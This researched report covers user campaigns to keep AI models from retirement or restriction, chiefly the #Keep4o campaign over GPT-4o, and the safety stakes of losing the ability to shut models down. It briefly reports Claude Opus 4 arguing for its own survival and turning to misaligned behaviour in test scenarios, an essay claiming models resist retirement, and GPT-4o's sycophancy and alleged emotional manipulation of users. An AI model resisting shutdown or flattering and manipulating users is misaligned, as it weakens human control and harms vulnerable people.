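# User Constituencies Defending AI Models Against Retirement or Restriction

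## What it means to retire or restrict a model, and who objects

AI developers withdraw older systems as they release new ones, and most users switch without complaint. Some object, and a few groups have organised to keep a particular system in service. The largest of these campaigns began in August 2025 over GPT-4o, a system that OpenAI offered in its chatbot ChatGPT. What these groups can achieve depends on how the company withdrew the system, because it can reverse most kinds of withdrawal, but one is permanent.

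### Models, apps and snapshots

A *model* is one trained AI system with its own name and behaviour, such as GPT-4o. Its behaviour comes from its *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. ChatGPT is an *app* that gives people a chat window, stores their conversations and passes their messages to one model or another. Users can sometimes pick the model from a menu, but software called a *router* may pick it for them or override their choice. Companies that want to build a model into their own products use the *API*, a programming interface that lets their software send requests to the model without going through the app, and they pay by the amount of text.

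The name "GPT-4o" refers to several versions of the model. OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-4o* lists three *snapshots*, from May, August and November 2024. These are fixed versions that developers can lock in so that the behaviour stays the same. The plain name "gpt-4o" is an alias for the August snapshot. The version people used in ChatGPT had its own entry in the API. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o*, its input price was twice as high ($5 against $2.50 per million tokens, or word fragments), and it had no dated snapshot, only the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest". ChatGPT users got whichever version OpenAI was serving at the time, so someone who asks for "GPT-4o" back may not mean any of the three dated versions.

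### Why developers retire models

*Retirement* is a developer's withdrawal of a model from an app or from the API. Developers also call this *deprecation*, though strictly that word means the advance notice. In OpenAI's API, a model is deprecated from the announcement until its shutdown date, but still works during that time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic, which develops Claude, promises at least 60 days on its *Model deprecations* page. Models do not last long under these rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot is dated September 2025, was retired on 30 November 2026.

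Companies retire models mainly because of the cost of keeping them available. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models public grow roughly in line with the number of models. Each model's weights have to sit in the memory of expensive chips however few people use it, so an unpopular model ties up hardware that a popular one could use. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023, when it announced that it would retire some older models in six months, partly to make better use of its computing capacity. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also cites reliability, declining usage and the wish to make it easier for developers to choose a model. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it argued that newer models now had the warmth and creative range people had valued, and that only 0.1% of users still chose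 GPT-4o on a given day.

Safety plays a smaller part in these explanations. Both companies describe the replacements as safer, and OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice if safety or legal compliance requires it. Outsiders cannot check the cost argument. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again as serving them becomes cheaper.

### Four ways to take a model away

**Removal from the app** means that the model disappears from the menu and another one answers instead. OpenAI did this to GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 and did not change the API that day. A company can reverse this quickly by restoring the menu entry and assigning hardware to the model, and OpenAI had already reversed an earlier removal of GPT-4o. Users with some technical skill can still reach a removed model through the API. This worked only partly for GPT-4o, because OpenAI removed the ChatGPT version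 from the API on 17 February and kept only the dated snapshots.

**Removal from the API** makes requests to the model fail, which breaks any software that still sends them. OpenAI is removing GPT-4o in stages. The May 2024 snapshot had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and the other two snapshots follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced the January date only three months ahead, half the notice its policy sets for generally available models. The company can undo an API removal as long as it keeps the weights. Customers cannot undo it, but some may still have ways to use a removed model. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate on their platforms.

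**Changed behaviour under the same name.** A model's behaviour can change without anything visibly disappearing. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 records that the API name "chat-latest" now points to a newer snapshot and that OpenAI will keep updating the model behind it. A *restriction* is a change, imposed by a company or a government, that limits what a model in service does or who may use it, such as a new rule about what it must refuse or a router that sends certain messages to a stricter model. Many restrictions also happen under an unchanged name. The company can go back to the earlier version if it kept one. Users are in a weak position even to complain, because they need outputs saved before the change to show that it happened.

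**Deleting the weights** is the only one of the four that nobody can undo. Training involves chance, so repeating it on the same data would produce a similar model, not the same one. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that retirement almost never means deleting the model. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz judged that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Deletion is complete only if every copy is destroyed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies.

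A campaign against retirement is therefore usually asking for something the company could still do.

### Who objects

Business customers mostly do not object when a model is retired or restricted. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts web software, that put the half-life of a model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. For these teams, switching can be as simple as changing one name in the code. Their behaviour is a poor guide to how people who talk to the same chatbot every evening respond to losing it.

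The developers who object have usually built something around one model, a position called *instrumental dependency*. On OpenAI's developer forum in 2026, one asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a genuine replacement for its behaviour, and another warned that losing an image model might break the visual identity of a game. Both protests were small, with 21 replies to the thread about the game and eight to the one about GPT-4.1. Researchers also complain that they can no longer repeat or compare studies once the model they studied is gone. One person on the same forum was looking for archived outputs from an old version of GPT-3.5.

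Other users feel *relational attachment*, a bond with a model as a friend, partner or confidant. The two motives overlap. According to OpenAI, the subscribers who got GPT-4o back in 2025 said both that they needed more time to move their creative work and that they liked its warmth. A replacement that does the same job as well resolves a complaint about work, but it may do nothing for someone who misses a companion.

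A few people object on behalf of the models themselves. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement and that retiring them is disrespectful. Newer models show much less aversion in the group's data, but Starlight suspects this is a sign of damage. The evidence is largely what models write when asked, and a system trained on human writing could write movingly about its own ending whether or not it had any preference about it. Anthropic takes the possibility of such preferences seriously enough to interview models before retiring them, but calls the risk to their welfare the most speculative of its concerns. It also has a more practical worry about how models act when they face replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude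 Opus 4 argued for its own survival, mostly by ethical means, but resorted to what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned behaviours when the scenario left it no other option.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for what people do when a product or an organisation gets worse. In a 1970 book he called leaving *exit*, and staying to complain *voice*. Exit is usually easy for the customer but gives the firm little information, while voice takes time and effort but can show the firm what is wrong. *Loyalty* makes people reluctant to leave and so gives voice a chance. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, an essay first printed in 1974, corrected the book on two points that apply well to AI users. First, exit can be hard even without loyalty, as when a firm has spent months teaching a supplier what it needs and would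 have to start again with another. A developer with hundreds of prompts tuned to one model is in the same position. Second, voice is not always a burden, because people sometimes come to value taking part in a movement for its own sake, as "the next best thing" to getting what it demands. A campaign can therefore continue after it has lost any realistic hope of success. Hirschman's scheme doesn't fully fit retirement, because his loyal customer stays with the firm, whereas a user loyal to a retired model can no longer use it and may cancel the subscription as a protest on the model's behalf.

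### From preference to faction

"Loyalty" is too loose a word for judging evidence about AI users, since it covers everything from a habit to a political allegiance. Four narrower terms separate the cases, and each has a sign an observer could look for.

| Step | Whose | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | One user's | Would pay for the model |
| Attachment | One user's | Grieves its loss |
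| Constituency | A group's | Campaigns in public to keep it |
| Faction | An organised group's | Backs the model or its maker across unrelated disputes, against other people and at a cost |

People need not go through these steps in order. A developer can join a campaign without feeling grief, and a user can grieve for months without telling anyone. Evidence for one step is therefore not evidence for the next. A thousand mournful posts establish attachment, but establishing a constituency requires joint action, such as a shared petition or a coordinated wave of cancellations.

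The demanding conditions on a faction come from philosophical work on loyalty. John Kleinig, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, defines it as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, where persisting may require sacrifice. On this view, conduct is a better test than strength of feeling. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence of loyalty. Kleinig also rejects the legal scholar George Fletcher's claim that loyalty always involves turning down a rival. Someone who gets up at two in the morning to fetch a stranded friend is loyal without rejecting anyone else. A user could likewise make real sacrifices for a model without opposing anyone. A faction, however, needs opponents and more than one quarrel. A group that disbands once it gets the model back is a constituency. Evidence of a faction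 would be the same people defending the same model, or its maker, in a dispute over copyright or export rules that doesn't affect whether they can keep using it.

### Why this bears on safety

Human control over AI depends partly on people being able to withdraw a system that turns out to be dangerous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Testing before release cannot replace that ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until the public has the model. The causes of lost control listed in the code all concern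 the model itself, and include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. But a shutdown also requires people who are willing to order it and people who are willing to accept it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that control could be lost through deliberate human decisions, but it is referring to decisions to release highly autonomous systems, not refusals to retire them. When users will not give a model up, withdrawing it can mean losing subscribers or votes, and enough such users could weaken everyone else's bargaining position over AI. In a small-scale example, GPT-4o's defenders delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months but did not prevent it.

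## The campaign to keep GPT-4o, August 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within days after users protested. When the company removed it again in February 2026, a better organised protest did not bring it back. Both protests involved the same company and model and were only six months apart, so comparing them helps show when such protests work.

### A popular model and a bad update

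OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stood for "omni", because the model could take in text, images and speech directly. In the launch demonstration, people interrupted the model and made it laugh, and it told a researcher who was panting on purpose to slow down. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. Campaigners still cite the post because it suggests that OpenAI advertised companionship before the company began to worry about it.

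GPT-4o became what most people meant by ChatGPT. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the campaign, Wu (2026) counts 451 days during which it was the default model. No other model has been the default for so long, leaving aside the original ChatGPT model. Wu also cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o.

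In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything users wrote and go along with plainly dangerous decisions, a fault usually called *sycophancy*. The company withdrew the update a few days later. In a follow-up post, OpenAI explained how it had got through the company's checks. Automated test results looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers disliked the change in tone, but OpenAI had not explicitly made sycophancy part of their hands-on testing. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably made the problem worse.

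OpenAI had therefore learned, before any protest began, that users' liking for a version of GPT-4o was weak evidence that the version was good for them. But the withdrawn update was only one version, in service for a few days, and campaigners resent its use to describe the model as a whole.

### August 2025: removed and restored

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and retired its older models from ChatGPT at the same time, with no notice period. According to the release notes, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the retired models were GPT-4o and seven others, and old conversations would open in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

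Angry users complained during a question-and-answer session that OpenAI's team was holding on Reddit. Some called the new model stupider, and the biggest complaint was the loss of GPT-4o. Altman soon agreed to let subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, choose GPT-4o again, and said the company would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep older models. Accounts differ on how quickly this happened. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) puts the return at less than 24 hours after the removal, the campaign's own chronology gives 48 hours, and Fortune (2026) describes Altman's announcement as coming days after the launch. Some of these accounts may date Altman's promise, and others the model's return.

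Two limits on the concession shaped the second dispute. Free users did not regain access, and whether the model stayed available depended on usage figures that only OpenAI could see.

The protest by now had a hashtag, #Keep4o, and The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that thousands of users rallied under it. Estimates of the protest's size vary with what people count. Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. Campaigners claim more than 300,000 posts in the first three weeks and estimate over a million in total, but do not explain how they reached the larger figure.

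### The router dispute

After GPT-4o returned to the menu, users who selected it could still get replies from another model. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced a router that would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, regardless of the model the user had selected. In the last week of September users noticed that another model was answering their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, and presented this as a safety measure.

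A new petition followed, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, which gathered 513 signatures. According to the petition, the app often switched users to another model after a single message while the label on the screen still read "4o", and OpenAI's support staff replied that this was expected behaviour. OpenAI had announced the general policy in advance, so the charge that it hid the router altogether is too strong. The complaint about labelling is harder to answer, because people were paying for a named model and the app displayed that name above another model's replies.

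The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) goes further and claims that the router reacted to any personal language, not just to signs of distress. It attributes this to an unidentified "independent technical analysis". A router that screens messages for emotional content could well make many such mistakes, but the press release does not give enough detail to check how many.

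In October 2025 the campaign seemed to be making progress. According to the press release, Altman conceded on 14 October that the rerouting had been too restrictive. In a livestream on 29 October he said OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, and he answered "Yes" when a user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting. Campaigners also cite his promise of "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. His statement about having no plans did not commit OpenAI to keeping the model, but the campaign says thousands of people renewed subscriptions because of these assurances.

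In November 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from the API in February 2026. According to the campaign, a spokesperson said there was no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT itself. On 6 November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon, but he later deleted the post. Wu treats such remarks as part of the dispute because they led users to question what the company thought of them.

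### The lawsuits

Families began suing OpenAI over GPT-4o in August 2025. Seven more suits were filed together in November, alleging that the model had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. The Tech Justice Law Project (2026), which represents plaintiffs, alleges that GPT-4o convinced young people that suicide was a solution to their troubles and drew adults away from reality and from the people who supported them. It also alleges that OpenAI knew early on that the model was particularly dangerous and launched it anyway to keep up with competitors, which the group says its lawsuits uncovered.

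The plaintiffs and the campaigners often describe the same behavior. A model that responds warmly for hours, remembers what the user has confided and rarely pushes back can feel like a lifeline to one person and seriously harm another. In its press release, the campaign rejects the label "emotionally dangerous" for GPT-4o and presents the model as an aid that autistic and disabled people in particular rely on. Each account could be true of some users, but lawsuits and testimonials can't show how common either experience was.

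### The second removal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, two smaller models and the first GPT-5 models. It explained GPT-4o's retirement separately, saying that it had used feedback from the subscribers who regained access to the model in 2025 to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added controls that let people make ChatGPT friendlier or more enthusiastic. It also said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but did not mention the lawsuits or sycophancy in the notice.

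The *Wall Street Journal* reported a reason for the retirement that OpenAI had left out. According to people briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and would rather move people to safer models. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits OpenAI's public claim in 2025 that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o.

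The 0.1% figure angered campaigners more than anything else in the notice. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition started three days later, objects that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT had for months been switching everyone else to GPT-5, so they had to switch back manually. The press release adds that OpenAI calculated the percentage from roughly 800 million users, most of whom had no access to GPT-4o. The *Journal*'s description of the app supports their account of how access worked. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a sub-menu for every new chat.

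The objection shows that 0.1% is a poor measure of how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if OpenAI had offered it to everyone on equal terms. The share among paying subscribers would have been more useful, but the notice did not give it. The objection does not show that the true demand was large. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and many people used it then only for that reason. By the *Journal*'s estimate, even 0.1% may have meant hundreds of thousands of people.

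OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on 13 February. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that organisations tailor to particular tasks. Individual subscribers, who had done most of the protesting, got no extension.

### What the campaigners did

The campaign was busiest in the two weeks before the retirement. When Altman appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not discuss the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more", which campaigners took as an insult.

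Four days later the press release set out three demands: access to the older models in ChatGPT, publication of the weights for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a signed apology. If OpenAI did not agree by the end of 12 February, members would cancel their subscriptions together the next day. The group also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate the company.

Some users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, but neither OpenAI nor the campaign has published a count, which is the biggest gap in the record. A count would show how strong the campaign was, because each cancellation costs OpenAI money and means the user gives something up. The available figures mostly measure easier forms of support.

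| Action | Started | Number taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 2025 | 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026 |
| First petition for open weights | 23 August 2025 | 1,966 signatures by May 2026 |
| Petition against the router | After GPT-5's launch | 513 signatures |
| Second petition for open weights (*Save GPT-4o*) | 1 February 2026 | 472 signatures by 11 October 2026 |
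| Campaigners' survey of users | December 2025 | 645 respondents |
| Vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters | 28 February 2026 | Just over 30 people |

The October figures come from *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an overview of the campaign on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng). It dates the main petition to April 2025, before OpenAI had removed anything, whereas GovTech's account has it circulating from the first removal in August. Either way, most of the signatures came before the retirement. GovTech reported 21,900 in mid-February 2026. Change.org's topic page *4o* listed 23,689 by May, and the total grew by only 241 over the next five months. The campaign has been much better at keeping existing supporters active than at finding new ones.

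The vigil in San Francisco took the most effort of these actions and was by far the smallest, with thirty participants. They brought placards and several hundred paper cranes, and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. Others could not have travelled there, so the turnout is a low estimate of how many people cared that much.

Much of the campaign's other work was gathering evidence. One supporter built an archive called the 4o Resonance Library, which held more than 1,070 testimonials in February 2026 and more than 1,300 by May. Two other supporters ran the survey and prepared its results for the justice departments of California and Delaware. Of the respondents with disabilities or health conditions, 90% had looked for an alternative to GPT-4o, and 95% of those who tried one said that it could not replace the model. Respondents had chosen to answer a survey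 organised by people campaigning for the model, so the results describe committed users and cannot be generalised to all GPT-4o users.

*Open Source GPT-4o* (Damore, 2025), a petition, presents the model as assistive technology for neurodivergent people and gives supporters step-by-step instructions for filing disability discrimination complaints with the US Department of Justice. It reports no result from these complaints.

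The campaign continued after the retirement. In May 2026, supporters rented a billboard in Times Square to celebrate GPT-4o's second birthday, TechRadar reported. That month the #Keep4o Community (2026) also sent OpenAI a case file asking for GPT-4o's return or, failing that, a "legacy tier". Subscribers would pay extra for a frozen copy of the model, with a daily limit on how much text they could process to control OpenAI's costs. This was the campaign's most practical proposal because it addressed the expense of keeping old models in service. The group asked for a written reply within three weeks. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI had not responded to the campaign by October.

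Campaigners also looked for audiences beyond the company. A written submission about #Keep4o reached the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which accepted submissions from outside government. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* (2026), a July post on a Google developer forum, relays the submission's argument that AI policy favours people with institutional backing and technical credentials over those who live with the decisions. The submission appears in a public database, but this is not evidence that any government took up the cause.

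### From "give it back" to "do not delete it"

According to 凤凰网, the campaigners kept asking for less. They first wanted GPT-4o back, then an end to OpenAI passing off other models as GPT-4o, then the weights, and finally a promise that the company would not delete the weights.

In late July 2026, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, even commercially. If OpenAI had not decided whether to publish the weights, the coalition asked it to at least promise publicly not to delete them. On 7 October, a longtime supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed an archive policy for all retired models, under which OpenAI would release only the trained models, without the training data, internal tools or methods. BlueBeba compared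 this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. One developer, in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, gave up any claim to access and asked only whether the company preserves or destroys the weights of models like GPT-4o.

Campaigners added more modest requests as fallbacks, but many still wanted the model itself. The requests did not follow as neat an order as the summary suggests. Damore created her petition for open weights in August 2025, although she has since rewritten at least part of the text to refer to the 2026 retirement. The May 2026 case file still included a request for full restoration.

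Open weights may also not be a smaller request than restoration. Publishing them would be cheaper for OpenAI, which would no longer have to run the model, but it would be irreversible and would put a model that plaintiffs blame for serious harm beyond the reach of OpenAI's safeguards. The coalition argued that this was acceptable because the *system card*, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4o, rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. That report dates from August 2024, seven months before the version the coalition wants, and none of those categories covers emotional manipulation. A promise not to delete the weights avoids all of these problems. Keeping that promise would cost little more than storage, and Anthropic had already made a similar commitment, which *Save GPT-4o* cites as a precedent.

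### The last versions leave the API

OpenAI has so far kept to its schedule for removing the dated snapshots from the API in stages. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported on 27 October that OpenAI had carried out the shutdown of older models scheduled for 23 October. The November copy of OpenAI's deprecations page no longer lists the May 2024 snapshot among those awaiting removal. As of 4 December, *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (Digital Matters, 2026) still listed the January 2027 shutdown of the other two snapshots.

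None of these snapshots is quite the model most campaigners remember. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to turn the improved version then in ChatGPT into a dated snapshot, but according to Wu, it never did. This helps explain why the opensource4o coalition asked specifically for the March 2025 weights.

The January deadline has drawn little organised resistance from developers. OpenAI recommends the newer GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that it costs less per token. The article also notes that OpenAI gave no reason for announcing the shutdown with half the usual notice. On 30 October someone complained about this on OpenAI's developer forum. By the second half of November the thread had 200 views and no replies.

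The latest protest suggests that users can become loyal to a familiar voice as well as a familiar model. On 10 November OpenAI announced that it would retire two older ChatGPT voice modes on 11 December, and users quickly started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). They want the old mode to stay alongside the new one, much as GPT-4o's defenders had asked for a permanent place in the menu.

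### Why the first protest won and the second lost

OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 for users who needed time and liked the model's warmth. In 2026 it justified removing the model again by arguing that it had met both needs, since subscribers had had six more months and the newer models were warmer. Campaigners disagreed about the warmth. They found GPT-5.1 colder than GPT-4o, and Wu's study of their posts found complaints about inadequate replacements well beyond the first weeks.

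The difference in notice is also documented, but its effect is an inference. In August 2025 users opened ChatGPT and found the model gone, sometimes in the middle of a project. Even people who weren't especially fond of GPT-4o then had a fair complaint about OpenAI's conduct. In 2026 users had fifteen days' notice. Campaigners considered that a broken promise, but it weakened the complaint that OpenAI had acted without warning, and the company could point out that it had kept to the date it announced.

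Legal exposure probably mattered, though nobody has shown that it decided the outcome. The lawsuits were only beginning in August 2025, but by January 2026 there were at least thirteen. The Tech Justice Law Project thinks it was no coincidence that OpenAI announced the retirement one day before a judge allowed the cases to be joined. The campaign made a similar argument in its press release, noting that the announcement came a day after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked OpenAI for financial information. Since the timing fits both explanations, it is weak evidence for either.

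The *Journal*'s report of the internal meetings is better evidence, but it concerns the difficulty of preventing harm, which a company might worry about with or without lawsuits. OpenAI's treatment of the API fits either motive. The company removed the ChatGPT version within days but let developers keep using the older snapshots for another eleven months. If the main concern was vulnerable people in long private conversations, the consumer app was the obvious place to start.

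The number and variety of people affected may be the most important difference. GPT-4o was the default for most ChatGPT users until OpenAI removed it, along with seven other models, in 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* put the app's audience at 700 million people a week. Many users disliked GPT-5 for reasons unrelated to companionship. Some protesters missed a friend, while others missed a work tool or resented losing a choice. Restoring one model for paying customers was a quick way for OpenAI to repair an unpopular launch.

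By February 2026 many of those allies had moved on. OpenAI's flawed usage figure and the petition's slow growth after the retirement both suggest this. The explanation is an inference, because OpenAI has never said how many subscribers threatened to leave on either occasion. If it is right, the success of August 2025 is weak evidence of the power of people attached to one model, because a much larger crowd helped them then, and OpenAI did not extend the deadline when they later protested largely on their own.

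## Other models users tried to save from retirement

Users have objected to losing other models, but usually in smaller numbers and for a shorter time than with GPT-4o, and the developers have usually retired the models anyway. The main exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic kept available to subscribers after officially retiring it. Its admirers included Anthropic staff.

### Soulmate closes, 2023

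Soulmate was a companion app in which people created and named a character and talked to it as a friend or partner. The app closed at the end of September 2023, and the characters disappeared with it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users organised digital funerals. A campaign could achieve little because the company had closed the whole service, leaving no app in which it could offer an old model again.

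The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 Soulmate users about the app's closure for her 2024 study *Deletion, departure, death*. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise her results, users moved back and forth between seeing the closure as the withdrawal of a technology, the end of a relationship and a literal death. Fifty-eight volunteers can't show how common each view was among all the app's users, but the study suggests that a person who talks about a chatbot's "death" may still be aware that it is software.

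Some users of companion apps try to avoid losing a companion by moving it to another model or service. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who studied posts in five Reddit communities, found that many people think of the companion as separate from the model and company behind it. One wrote that a companion had started on GPT and was "now running in Kindroid", a rival service. Others copied chat logs, character descriptions and stored memories to carry over what they called the companion's essence.

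In Hirschman's terms, anyone who believes this can exit, because they can take the companion with them. People who love how GPT-4o itself writes don't have that option, since another company's model will write differently whatever they paste into it. This may be one reason Soulmate's users held funerals when it shut down but didn't mount a long campaign, even though they lost more than OpenAI's users did.

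### A funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet and two older models on 21 July 2025, after giving six months' notice. Less than two weeks later, more than 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse to mourn Claude 3 Sonnet, *WIRED* reported. They gave eulogies and staged a ritual to bring the model back to life.

The funeral drew several times as many people as the vigil for GPT-4o outside OpenAI's headquarters the following February. But an evening out with friends takes less commitment than a protest, and many San Francisco residents work with AI. The mourners also weren't bargaining with Anthropic, as the #Keep4o group did with OpenAI. The event is good evidence that people felt attached to the model, sometimes playfully, but weak evidence that they were a constituency defending it.

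Anthropic did not bring Claude 3 Sonnet back. Three months after the funeral, it explained its promise to keep the weights of its released models but did not mention the event.

### What Anthropic promised

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic published commitments that include keeping the weights of its released models and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on. It calls this a "small and low-cost first step", which is fair, since users who miss a model can't talk to it while it is only stored.

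Anthropic also promised to interview each model when deprecating it. Staff ask about the model's development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about how to build and deploy future models, though Anthropic did not promise to act on them. They keep the transcripts and their own analysis with the model's weights.

Anthropic first tried the procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6, the usual name for the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which it had retired a week before the announcement. The model's answers about its own retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview procedure and published a trial support page for people switching between models. Both requests were easy to grant, so this case is little evidence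 of how the company would respond to a harder one.

### Claude Opus 3 stays

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic announced its retirement in June 2025 and retired it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying subscribers to the Claude app can still use it, and developers can request API access. The company says it intends to approve these requests liberally.

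Anthropic said it chose Opus 3 because the model is sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues, researchers find it interesting, and many users love it. Its popularity clearly helped, but so did its admirers inside Anthropic, which had to pay for the hardware. Anthropic did not present the decision as a response to a protest, and it gave no figures for how many people had asked to keep the model.

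Anthropic's second concession was to Opus 3 itself, which got a newsletter, *Claude's Corner*, with an essay a week for at least three months. In its interview, the model had said it was at peace with its retirement but wanted to keep exploring subjects it cared about and sharing its writing. Staff suggested a blog, and it agreed. They review the essays, post them unedited, and say they would veto one only for a strong reason.

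Anthropic concedes that interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, because the answers depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the interviewer. For example, Anthropic describes the blog as a response to Opus 3's request for a channel, but also says that its staff came up with the idea of a blog.

Anthropic has kept these commitments in place but has not made the exception for Opus 3 a general rule. It said at the time that it was not promising the same for every model. By the end of November 2026 it had retired seven more models from its API, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to be retired on 22 January 2027. Under its current stated policy, Anthropic still promises to keep the weights but does not promise access to the models.

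### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has handled objections case by case and has not made the promise about weights that GPT-4o's defenders asked for. Even after Anthropic's commitments, Mowshowitz thought much remained to be done, especially in finding practical ways to keep some access to old models. In a June 2026 comparison of company practices, Caswell still singled out storing and interviewing old models as something "at least one company" was doing.

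OpenAI now also replaces its models much faster than it did when GPT-4o was current. In September 2026, Дорошенко reported in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу* (Gagadget, a Ukrainian technology site) that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months after its release. The change applied to both free and paying users, whom OpenAI directed to GPT-5.6 Sol.

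In November OpenAI announced that it would also retire GPT-5.6. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) gives the retirement date as 23 December and reports that users losing their favourite model protested on X. They considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, and one called the change "painful", according to Blake's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Anyone who switched to GPT-5.6 on the day GPT-5.5 was retired will have had it for ten weeks.

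People complained about losing GPT-5.6 after only a few months with it, so a strong preference can form in less time than GPT-4o was available. That preference may not be enough to support a campaign, since early complaints are easy to make and common after any change to a popular app. Stronger evidence would be people still organising for GPT-5.6 next summer, as they were for GPT-4o eight months after it left ChatGPT. Rapid replacement might give people too little time with each model to develop lasting loyalty, but it might also make them attached to the few models that stay.

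GPT-4.5 is a less visible case. OpenAI released this large model in February 2025, removed it from the API that July and kept it in ChatGPT until June 2026. Its users objected too, but OpenAI retired it anyway.

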